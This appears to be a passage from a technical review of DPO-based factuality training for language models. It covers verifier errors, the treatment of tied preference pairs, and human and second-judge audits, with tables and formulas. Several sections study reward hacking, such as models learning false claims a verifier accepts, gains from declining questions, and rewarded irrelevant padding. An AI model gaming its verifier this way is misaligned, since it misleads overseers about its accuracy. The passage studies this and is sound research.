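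Even a correct factual filter leaves other differences in the data. In Ye and colleagues' study, ChatGPT preferred the summaries written before factuality training in seven of eight comparisons of overall quality. Its explanations indicated that these summaries were more detailed, while those written after training were more abstract and left out some details that could have been wrong. The experiment does not separate the filter's effect from that of factuality training in general.

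Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, explain why removing pairs does not remove such side effects. They trained a model on pairs with a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. In about two thirds of the pairs, the model's answer was factually correct and differed from the reference only in style. Dropping these pairs would still leave a consistent difference in style in the remaining third.

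They illustrate the problem with five pairs, of which two contain a factual difference and three differ only in style. If every pair contributes one unit of style, plain DPO learns five units of style and two of fact. Dropping the three style-only pairs leaves two units of each. Yamamoto and Kawahara instead reverse those three pairs and give each a weight of 2/3, so the style units add up to

$$2 - 3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0,$$

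while the two units of fact remain. This cancellation holds only at the start of training and assumes the same style difference in every pair. In most factuality pipelines, both responses come from one model, so the style difference should be smaller. But if the more precise response is usually shorter or vaguer, every pair that passes the filter will add to the same bias.

Filters can also become less accurate as the model improves. If VERI-DPO's flag kept the same error rates while training reduced the share of contradicted claims from 8% to 2%, the share of flags that are correct would fall from 29% to about 9%. If a second round of training then required a flag in every rejected summary, most of those flags would be false alarms.

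Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, identify a related problem with testing a verifier on new outputs. They study tasks in which an answer must pass two checks, such as having the right format and the right result. They measure a verifier by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random successful answer above a random failed one. If a share $q$ of the failed answers pass the first check, even a perfect verifier for that check has an AUC of only

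$$1 - \frac{q}{2}.$$

On school mathematics problems, DPO taught a model to use the right format almost every time. A perfect format checker's AUC then fell from 0.92 to 0.52, although the checker had not changed. The same thing happened in engine design when models of two sizes were trained with DPO, using either the sum of two verifier scores or a hard gate. After training with either method, between 92% and 98% of the failed designs passed the feasibility check.

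Retraining a verifier because its AUC has dropped on new outputs could make the next round of filtering worse. In an experiment on choosing programs to process heart signals within hardware limits, Cieślak and Łubiński retrained a verifier of those limits whenever its AUC on new outputs had dropped by at least 0.05. When they retrained it with labels for overall success, its average AUC for detecting violations in the original model's outputs fell from 1.00 to 0.72, and the share of selected programs that broke a limit rose from 14.8% to 17.9%. Retraining with labels for the limits, and with outputs from the original model mixed in, avoided the damage. A factuality pipeline that trains in rounds could keep a labelled set of early answers, including their false claims, and test its verifier on those as well as on new samples.

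## Ties: discarding them or learning from them

All the filters described so far drop pairs with equal scores. Whether that wastes useful data depends partly on why the scores are equal.

### Why two scores come out equal

Two responses may really be equally factual. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) show such a pair from UltraFeedback, a large set of answers scored by GPT-4. Both answers say that Ninette de Valois was a dancer and choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet in London, and both score 8.5. They differ only in wording, except that one adds that its confidence is 95%. The version of the dataset used for DPO still labels one as chosen.

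Responses can also tie when they contain few claims, because factual precision can then take only a few values. Five claims allow only six scores, so two biographies of Ambani can each score 4/5 although one gives the wrong birthplace and the other an outdated net worth. Splitting the claims more finely would often break the tie.

Verifier errors can also give equal scores to responses that differ in factual precision. In the earlier worked example, the scores tied 14.4% of the time, even though one response always had two more true claims than the other. Suppose instead that responses have 20 claims each and their true precision varies with a standard deviation of 0.10, while the verifier's error rates stay the same. By a normal approximation, about 80% of tied pairs would differ by at least one true claim. The average difference in precision would be 0.08 for tied pairs, compared with 0.11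 for random pairs, so a tied score is weak evidence that two responses are equally factual.

A response with 8 true claims out of 10 and one with 24 out of 30 have the same factual precision, even if the verifier makes no errors. Discarding this pair as a tie leaves undecided whether 16 more true claims are worth four more false ones. Factual precision can't be used to decide this, but other scores can. If the false claims contradict the source and nothing is repeated, VERI-DPO's score is 9 for the longer response and 4.5 for the shorter one, although its limit on claim counts would exclude the pair.

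### The case for discarding

DPO has no outcome for a tie, so even a tied pair needs one response labelled as chosen. Training then pushes the model towards that response with the full starting weight of 0.5, even if the order was arbitrary. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) argues that near-tied pairs make the training signal noisier and pull the model in conflicting directions. Xiao and colleagues found that pairs with small reward gaps trained poorly, although no type of pair they tried made the model worse than it was before DPO.

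Discarding ties also does little harm when a pipeline forms many pairs per prompt. For biographies, Tian and colleagues used ten answers per prompt and kept every unequal pair, so each answer in a discarded tie could still appear in up to eight other pairs. If a pipeline draws only two answers per prompt, however, a tie removes the prompt from the training data.

### Two models with room for a tie

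In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) object that discarding ties wastes judgements that were expensive to collect. They replace the Bradley-Terry model in DPO with either of two older models that give ties their own probability.

Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge cannot notice differences below some threshold $\alpha$. In terms of DPO's margin $h$, and with $\nu_{RK} = e^{\alpha}$, their model is

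$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(h-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (\nu_{RK}^2-1)\,\sigma(h-\alpha)\,\sigma(-h-\alpha).$$

Davidson (1970) instead made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two responses' chances of winning:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-h}+2\nu_D e^{-h/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu_D\, e^{-h/2}\,P(\text{win}).$$

The constants $\nu_{RK}$ and $\nu_D$ set how common ties are. At $\nu_{RK}=1$ or $\nu_D=0$, ties have zero probability and the models reduce to Bradley-Terry. Chen, Yang and colleagues use $\nu_{RK}=3$ and $\nu_D=1$, so two equally good responses tie half the time.

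The new losses, DPO-RK and DPO-D, are $-\log P(\text{win})$ for a clear pair and $-\log P(\text{tie})$ for a tied one. Leaving out constants, the losses on a tied pair are

$$-\log\sigma(h-\alpha)-\log\sigma(-h-\alpha) \quad\text{(DPO-RK)}, \qquad \log\!\big(1+e^{-h}+2\nu_D e^{-h/2}\big)+\tfrac{h}{2} \quad\text{(DPO-D)}.$$

Both are lowest at $h=0$.

Label-smoothed DPO can do the same job without a new model. Its weight on a pair is $\sigma(-h)-\epsilon$, which for $\epsilon = 0.5$ becomes

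$$\sigma(-h)-\tfrac{1}{2} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\left(\tfrac{h}{2}\right).$$

This has the opposite sign to $h$, so training moves the margin toward zero. A tie can therefore be written as a soft label of 0.5. The result is the limit of the Davidson tie loss as $\nu_D$ approaches zero, and half the limit of the Rao-Kupper tie loss as $\nu_{RK}$ approaches 1.

The table shows the weight on a tied pair at three margins. A negative weight reduces the margin. The first row covers the case where the arbitrary order matches the model's preference.

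| Treatment of the tie | $h = 0$ | $h = 2$ | $h = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, arbitrary order | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Soft label of 0.5 | 0 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| DPO-RK | 0 | −0.67 | −0.94 |
| DPO-D | 0 | −0.23 | −0.38 |

The last three treatments have no effect at the start of training. Once other pairs have led the model to separate the two tied responses, these treatments limit the separation. In GDPO, by contrast, labelling a tie 0.5 has the same effect as discarding it.

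Forcing an order on tied responses does limited damage if the order is random. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that preferences follow the Rao-Kupper model and that annotators who see a tie pick a winner at random. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels underestimates the size of every reward difference but keeps its sign. With $\nu_{RK}=3$, a true difference of 2 shrinks to 1.61 and a difference of 1 to 0.77.

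### Adding ties to translation and summary data

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the losses on Chinese-to-English and French-to-English translation, using a 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ model. For each sentence, they sampled 32 translations and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, so half the data were ties. For plain DPO, they labelled the slightly higher-scoring translation in each tie as chosen.

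They also trained Pythia-2.8B on Reddit summaries. That dataset has no marked ties, so they first trained a model on all of it and treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as a tie. This gave about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the pairs.

The next table gives each method's best score over several values of $\beta$. The number in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model, which measures how far training has shifted the model's output probabilities. Where several runs shared the best score, the table gives the lowest of their divergences. It leaves out one plain DPO run on Chinese that scored 67.7 by writing long, repetitive translations.

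| Training | Chinese, BLEURT | French, BLEURT | Summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 61.6 | 74.8 | 37.5% |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29.0) | 76.5 (10.7) | 71.5% (57.1) |
| DPO, ties added | 66.6 (18.2) | 76.4 (8.5) | 69.5% (70.7) |
| DPO-RK, ties added | 67.1 (11.7) | 76.6 (13.3) | 68.0% (12.5) |
| DPO-D, ties added | 67.1 (13.3) | 76.6 (10.3) | 71.5% (54.1) |

Adding ties to plain DPO lowered its best score on all three tasks, though hardly at all on French. The tie-aware losses avoided most of that drop, but did not clearly outperform plain DPO trained only on clear pairs. Their main advantage was reaching similar scores while staying closer to the reference model. On Chinese, they matched the best score at less than half the divergence. On summaries, models trained with either tie-aware loss won about 68% of comparisons at a divergence near 12.5, whereas plain DPO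 on clear pairs won 62.5% to 63.7% at divergences between 10 and 27.

Each summarization win rate comes from one training run and 256 test summaries, so its 95% confidence interval is about six points either way. The translation results partly depend on using BLEURT both to rank the training pairs and to score the models. On COMET, a second measure, the tie-aware losses still beat plain DPO trained with ties on Chinese (81.1 against 80.6). On French they did not: plain DPO scored 86.5 with or without ties, and the tie-aware losses scored 86.1 and 86.3. One DPO-D run on French produced translations more than four times too long but still scored 76.1 on BLEURT.

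Adding ties also does not always reduce the divergence at a fixed $\beta$. On summaries at $\beta = 0.1$, adding them to plain DPO reduced the divergence from 26.8 to 17.2, but the divergence was 40.5 with DPO-RK and 54.1 with DPO-D. Both variants train toward larger margins on clear pairs, and the summary data had too few ties to offset this. In the Chinese data, where half the pairs were ties, both variants stayed much closer to the reference model than plain DPO on clear pairs at the same $\beta$.

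The strongest argument against discarding ties is how the models ranked new ones. On held-out tied translations, the model trained without ties had margins with a standard deviation of 13.2 at $\beta = 0.1$, compared with 1.3 for DPO-RK and 2.0 for DPO-D. It strongly preferred one of two equally good translations, in no consistent direction. A factuality model trained only on clear pairs might similarly develop strong preferences between equally accurate answers.

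### Tests on other data

Guo and colleagues tried a Rao-Kupper loss with a smaller threshold ($\alpha = 0.5$) on UltraFeedback, whose score covers truthfulness and other qualities. Each training set had 20,000 pairs, so ties replaced clear pairs instead of adding to them. They also used Chatarena, a set of conversations with human preference labels. The table shows how often a trained Mistral-7B ranked untied test pairs correctly.

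| Loss | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Chatarena, no ties | Chatarena, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.4 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 76.3 |
| Rao-Kupper loss | 77.2 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 78.5 |

Training on ties made plain DPO slightly worse on both datasets. It helped the Rao-Kupper loss only on Chatarena, where people had labeled the ties. On UltraFeedback, the Rao-Kupper loss outperformed plain DPO even without ties, so part of its benefit may come from the larger margin it requires on clear pairs. The differences are small for a test set of 1,500 pairs.

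Few experiments directly compare giving ties a soft label of 0.5 with discarding them. *RENEW* (2026) makes this comparison for models that predict how a simple game will develop, where a tie means two predictions have exactly the same error. Over five runs in each of three games, neither choice was consistently better, and most differences fell within the confidence intervals. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses a tie-aware loss for a reward model that judges video, because training with the ordinary loss often leaves sizeable score margins between tied clips.

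*PLC-DPO* does not need ties in the data. During training, it estimates whether each pair is correctly ordered, flipped or tied by comparing the pair's margin with a running average. Pairs near the average count mostly as ties, and their loss is $\log(1+e^{|h|})$. Unlike the other tie losses, this one pulls the margin towards zero with a weight of at least 0.5, however small the margin already is. The method won 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO on average, against 55.5% for the next-best method, but this figure reflects all three estimates together. The method also treats the model's uncertainty about a pair as a sign of a tie. In factuality data, a model may be uncertain between two birthplaces because it has not yet learnt which is right.

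### What this means for factuality data

None of these experiments used pairs tied on factual precision, but the worked example gives some idea of what would happen if they had. If the model cannot distinguish which of many such pairs the verifier has misjudged, its average margin settles at the following values.

| Treatment of ties | Margin at balance |
|---|---|
| Discard | 1.48 |
| Soft label of 0.5 | 1.21 |
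| DPO-RK, $\nu_{RK}=3$ | 1.76 |
| DPO-D, $\nu_D=1$ | 2.41 |

The model learns the right order under every treatment of ties, so the choice of treatment matters less than the flip rate among the untied pairs. The two tie-aware losses give larger margins because their constants imply that equally good responses tie half the time. With 20 claims and the example's error rates, two equally factual responses would tie only about 19% of the time, which corresponds to $\nu_{RK} \approx 1.5$ or $\nu_D \approx 0.23$. A pipeline that used the published constants would probably need a larger $\beta$ to keep the model equally close to the reference.

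Discarding score ties therefore seems a reasonable default when each prompt has many samples. Ties look more useful when a designer knows that two responses are equally factual and wants the model to ignore some other difference between them. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study such ties in *Selective Tie Learning*. They change an irrelevant feature of a preferred response and train on the original and changed versions as equals. In their theory, which assumes a log-linear model, these ties can reduce the model's reliance on that feature.

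One could create a tie for factuality training by rewriting a chosen biography to make the same claims in different words. The two versions would be tied whatever scores the verifier gave them, and training on them might counteract a verifier's bias against paraphrase. Pairs with equal precision but different lengths could similarly offset a learnt preference for short answers. Neither use has been tested on factuality data.

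Moya and colleagues also show that the most useful ties, on average, are those to which the model currently gives the largest margins. Selecting the ties with the largest margins suits constructed ties but could backfire on score ties. If the model gives a large margin to two responses with equal scores, the margin may reflect a real difference that the verifier missed.

Pairs on which two verifiers disagree should not automatically count as ties. Suppose one verifier ranks 85% of pairs correctly and the other 70%, with independent errors. They will disagree on 36% of pairs, and the better verifier will be right on

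$$\frac{0.85\times 0.30}{0.85\times 0.30 + 0.15\times 0.70} = 71\%$$

of those. A soft label of 0.71 would keep this information, and in GDPO it would give the pair 42% of the usual starting push. Equally reliable verifiers would leave the order open, but one response could still be far more factual if one verifier had made a serious mistake. Dropping the pair is then safer than pulling its margin to zero, which would undo anything the model had correctly learnt from other pairs. Two verifiers that each give the responses nearly equal scores provide better evidence of a tie, provided they do not rely on the same faulty search results.

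## Checks of trained models by people and by a second judge

A model trained on a verifier's labels may have learnt the verifier's mistakes, and testing it with the same verifier would count those mistakes as improvements. As before, $s$ and $f$ are the shares of true and false claims that the verifier accepts. A model with true precision $p$ then has an expected score of $sp + f(1-p)$. Training is meant to raise $p$, but it can also raise $s$ or $f$ by changing which claims the model makes. The table starts from the error rates that the VeriScore audit implies for general questions.

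| Model | $s$ | $f$ | True precision | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Makes fewer false claims | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Makes false claims that the verifier tends to accept | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Makes true claims that are easier to look up | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The verifier can give the same score, 0.64, to a model that has become more accurate and to one that has only learnt which false claims the verifier accepts. Telling them apart requires human readers, or at least a second judge that makes different mistakes from the verifier.

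*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this kind of divergence in training on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini, one of the training verifiers, agreed with a panel of reference judges on 76% to 82% of verdicts. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, performance on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a verifier that agreed with the panel on 92% of verdicts, performance was still improving at the last checkpoint.

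### An early human check

In 2023, Tian and colleagues had raters from the online platform Prolific check answers from their Llama-1 model. The raters received a prompt, an answer and the title of a Wikipedia article to check it against. They counted the facts in the answer and how many were incorrect, so their counts did not depend on the verifier's list of claims. The table compares the model before and after DPO on pairs ranked by FActScore.

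| Answers and judge | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, human raters | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 |
| Biographies, FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 |
| Medical answers, human raters | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 |
| Medical answers, FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 |

The human raters found a large improvement on both biographies and medical answers. On biographies, the gain in human scores was close to the gain in FActScore, although FActScore was about eight points higher than the human scores for both models. On medical answers, the gain in FActScore was almost ten points larger than the gain in human scores.

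The gain of 27.2 is about 1.5 times the gain of 17.6. A verifier with fixed error rates could not produce that excess, because it multiplies the true gain by $J$, which is at most 1. Either FActScore's error rates shifted in favour of the trained model, or chance distorted the comparison.

Both explanations are plausible. The trained model wrote simpler and more direct sentences, which may be easier for a verifier to match to an article. FActScore's score for the medical answers was 13 points below the raters' figure before training and 3 points below it afterwards, so the verifier may have rejected fewer true claims rather than accepted more false ones.

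But the sample also looks unusual, because on the full set of medical questions the same model's FActScore rose by only 7.7 points, from 63.0% to 70.7%. The full test gave no credit for irrelevant facts, which may explain part of the difference. The paper gives neither the number of raters nor the number of answers they read, so the human figures have no confidence interval. They are good evidence that the model improved, but only weak evidence of the size of the improvement.

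The raters also worked from Wikipedia, as FActScore did, so the two could share mistakes.

Tian and colleagues also had GPT-4 count errors, and its average counts correlated closely with FActScore's. GPT-4 rated the trained model as less conversational on 31 of 40 questions. Some of the trained model's biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order, which factual precision does not measure.

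### A second judge and human readers for hospital summaries

Liu and colleagues checked VERI-DPO, their model for hospital summaries, with both a second automated judge and human readers. They tested it on 120 prompts from 20 patients whose records they had kept out of training. The verifier that had ranked the training pairs scored the summaries, and so did GPT-4o, which was not used to build the pairs or choose the model.

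The table includes two alternatives to DPO. One fine-tunes the model on the chosen summaries alone. The other draws eight summaries from the original model, with no further training, and keeps the one the verifier scores highest.

| Model | Contradicted claims, training verifier | Contradicted claims, GPT-4o | Supported claims per summary, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7% | 11.6% | 12.0 |
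| Fine-tuned on chosen summaries | 10.1% | 10.0% | 12.8 |
| Best of eight | 3.4% | 8.3% | 14.4 |
| VERI-DPO | 1.9% | 6.4% | 14.6 |

VERI-DPO reduced the rate of contradicted claims by 8.8 points according to the training verifier and by 5.2 points according to GPT-4o. The reductions averaged by patient were 8.7 points (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 11.1) and 5.8 points (3.4 to 8.0), respectively. Each judge found a lower rate for 18 of the 20 patients. The summaries grew longer and contained more supported claims, so the reduction did not come from shorter summaries.

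The smaller reduction under GPT-4o does not prove that the model had learnt to exploit its verifier, because the two judges had different evidence and GPT-4o also makes mistakes. The verifier searched the patient's record for each claim, while GPT-4o had only the excerpts supplied with the prompt. Suppose GPT-4o catches 80% of contradicted claims and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would then measure a true fall from 9% to 2% as a fall from 11.8% to 6.5%, which is very close to what it reported, and the real improvement would be larger than its figures indicate. If GPT-4o makes few mistakes, however, the training verifier overstated the improvement. Human labels on the individual claims could distinguish these cases.

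The best-of-eight results show that the judges can diverge without any training. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight summaries reduced contradicted claims by 7.3 points under the verifier but only 3.3 under GPT-4o. Part of that difference probably comes from the effect, calculated earlier, of picking the best of several noisy scores. VERI-DPO writes a single summary, so its difference between the judges cannot come from selection and must come mainly from lasting disagreements between them, including any verifier errors that the model learnt to use.

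Two researchers who specialise in clinical text then compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary came from the original model and which from VERI-DPO. Both researchers judged every pair, but they saw the two summaries in opposite orders.

| Question | VERI-DPO preferred | Original preferred | Tie or other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more faithful to the evidence? | 56 | 18 | 26 |
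| Which keeps more of the important information? | 47 | 20 | 33 |
| Which is the better draft overall? | 51 | 19 | 30 |

The 100 assessments cover only 50 pairs, so they are not independent. Liu and colleagues averaged them by patient and found a preference for VERI-DPO on faithfulness of 0.39 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.59. The researchers who made the assessments gave the same answer in 58% to 64% of cases, depending on the question, with a kappa of 0.36 to 0.41. They were not practising clinicians, and they compared whole summaries instead of labelling claims. Their judgements support the finding of an improvement but do not show which automated judge measured its size correctly.

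A larger test used 1,000 patients from a later collection of hospital records with the same origin. Liu and colleagues fixed the model, the prompts and the analysis before seeing any results. Both judges labelled the same claims.

| | Original | VERI-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted claims, training verifier | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Contradicted claims, GPT-4o | 11.2% | 10.2% |
| Summaries with a contradicted claim, training verifier | 17.8% | 9.0% |
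| Summaries with a contradicted claim, GPT-4o | 58.5% | 54.4% |

The rate of contradicted claims fell by about one percentage point by both judges' measurements. That halved the rate measured by the training verifier but cut the rate measured by GPT-4o by less than a tenth, and more than half of the summaries still contain a contradiction according to GPT-4o. The training verifier's figures alone would give a much more favourable impression of the model.

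Measured with GPT-4o, the share of contradicted claims fell by less than a fifth as many percentage points here as in the first test. A lower starting rate does not explain the smaller gain, because the original model's share was almost the same in both tests. These summaries were shorter, with about 10 claims instead of 18, so the tests are not fully comparable. Still, much of VERI-DPO's benefit may be specific to records like those it was trained on.

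### Accurate answers that are less useful

Even an accurate judge of factuality can miss a decline in other qualities of the answers. Chen and colleagues report that optimising for factual precision alone leads to shorter and less detailed answers, and that rewarding supported claims encourages true statements that stray from the question.

Their comparison of training methods shows both effects. The online runs used reinforcement learning instead of fixed pairs. The figures are averages over six tests, and the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

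| Training | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning on the most precise of ten answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Online, precision reward | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Online, precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Online, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

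Fine-tuning on the most precise answers cut the number of supported claims by a quarter. The model with the highest precision and the most supported claims had the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues examined its answers and found general statements that were correct but less relevant.

The precision reward did not shorten answers in the online runs, probably because it divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. An answer with one claim, which is supported, scores 0.50, and an answer with fifty claims, all supported, scores 0.98.

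Chen and colleagues conclude that online training improves factuality without the loss of quality seen with DPO. In their main comparison, online training had a win rate of 54.4% and DPO had 37.8%, but the online reward included a relevance judge and the DPO pairs did not. With precision as the only reward, online training reached 43.5%. By that measure, about 6 of the 17 points come from the switch to online training and about 11 from the relevance judge. Adding the judge lowered precision by less than two points.

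The factuality scores are only partly independent of training. Chen and colleagues trained with a fast version of VeriScore built on one language model and tested with the original version, which uses different models. Both versions searched Google and followed the same procedure, so they could share many errors. Nobody checked the answers by hand. The paper gives cost as the reason, but at $4 per response, checking 100 answers from each of two models would have cost $800.

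### Five methods under one evaluation

Amatya and colleagues ran a broader outside check in October 2026. They tried to reproduce five factuality methods in their original settings, then trained all five from the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them the same way.

| Method | Main training signal |
|---|---|
| FLAME | DPO on pairs, with answers to factual questions ranked by factual precision |
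| FactAlign | Answers and single sentences labelled desirable or undesirable |
| KnowRL | Online reward for short answers, with credit for declining to answer |
| FactGRPO | The online method of Chen and colleagues |
| FAITH | Online reward for short answers, with an estimate in the prompt of whether the model knows the answer |

None of the five fully reproduced its published results. FLAME's biographies scored 2.6 points higher on FActScore than those of a model with ordinary fine-tuning and DPO, compared with a published advantage of 5.6 points. Part of the 2.6-point advantage came from fine-tuning, after which FLAME scored 54.6 and the other model 53.9. The rest arose during DPO, because factuality DPO lowered FLAME's score only to 54.2, while ordinary DPO lowered the other model's to 51.6. The published scores also fell during both kinds of DPO.

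FactAlign's released model kept an advantage over its base model, making 12.0 unsupported claims per answer instead of 14.7, and 32.4 supported claims instead of 30.5. Amatya and colleagues also retrained a version on a smaller model, without the general-purpose data used in the original training, and it did worse than its own base model.

KnowRL's released model reproduced its published gain on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but only because the score excludes questions that the model declines to answer. Before training, the model attempted about 449 of 500 questions and got nine right, or 2.0% of its attempts. After training, it attempted about 35 and got two right, or 5.7%.

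For the common test, Amatya and colleagues scored long answers with VeriScore. They also recalculated the scores after a language model had removed claims irrelevant to the question.

| Model | Claims per biography | Precision, biographies | Same, relevant claims only | Precision, general questions | Same, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
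| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

None of the methods that still wrote full-length answers had significantly higher precision than the original model, and KnowRL was significantly worse on biographies. Removing irrelevant claims dropped the original model from second to fifth on biographies, and FactGRPO from first to a tie for fourth on general questions. Most of these differences are too small to establish a ranking, and the study's human audit found that the filter also removed many relevant claims.

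FAITH ranks first on biographies because its biographies average only three words. It was fine-tuned on short answers to quiz-like questions. On general questions it ranks last, because VeriScore extracts no claims from most of its answers, which are scored as zero precision. Excluding those answers raises its precision from 10.1% to 78.1%, the highest figure in the table. These two percentages imply that only about 13% of its answers, or 32 of 248, contained a claim.

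F1@K avoids this problem by including detail, but it requires another arbitrary choice, the target number of supported claims $K$. It is the harmonic mean of precision and the ratio of supported claims to $K$, with the ratio capped at 1. With a target of 20 and irrelevant claims removed, FactGRPO scored 0.342 on biographies, compared with 0.325 for the original model and 0.036 for FAITH. FactGRPO's small advantage over the original model was statistically significant, but it lost significance when Amatya and colleagues raised the target to 23, the median number of claims after they added another run to the comparison.

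The models' ranking also changed with the evidence source. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results, FLAME and FactGRPO moved from below the original model to above it, and FactGRPO's advantage was significant.

The effects were larger on short questions. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, fell from 41.6% to 23.1% with FactGRPO and to 17.0% with FAITH. A second judge changed up to a third of the grades on this test but confirmed both drops. On SimpleQA, the original model declined to answer 81% of the questions and answered 15% wrongly. FactGRPO declined 41% and answered 53% wrongly, while the share of correct answers rose only from 3.4% to 5.2%. Nearly all of this change had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning, before the model received any reward from the verifier.

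### Weak training or a weak reward

Amatya and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement largely to rewards that favour length, format or brevity over factuality. FactGRPO can also reward irrelevant text. In a run without its relevance term, one answer received 0.84 for factuality even though it consisted of a statement that no information was available about a humorist called Shaolin, followed by a description of the Shaolin Temple in China. The full reward adds at most 0.1 for relevance, which is too little to outweigh such a score.

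There is less evidence that training increased this padding, because the original model also writes irrelevant claims. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the original model's precision by 6.8 points on biographies and 12.7 on general questions, and lowered FactGRPO's by 4.1 and 15.3 points.

Light training is at least as likely to explain FactGRPO's result. Amatya and colleagues trained it for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published amount, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Its average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, so the run cannot show whether a large gain in that reward would survive an independent check.

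FLAME, the only one of the five methods that uses DPO, was also at a disadvantage in the common test. FLAME fine-tunes a model on its own answers to factual questions, but Amatya and colleagues reused answers from the older Llama-2 70B instead. The resulting model's answers scored lower on FLAME's factuality reward per thousand words than the original model's answers. Amatya and colleagues also trained only once with each method, so it is unclear how much a second run would differ.
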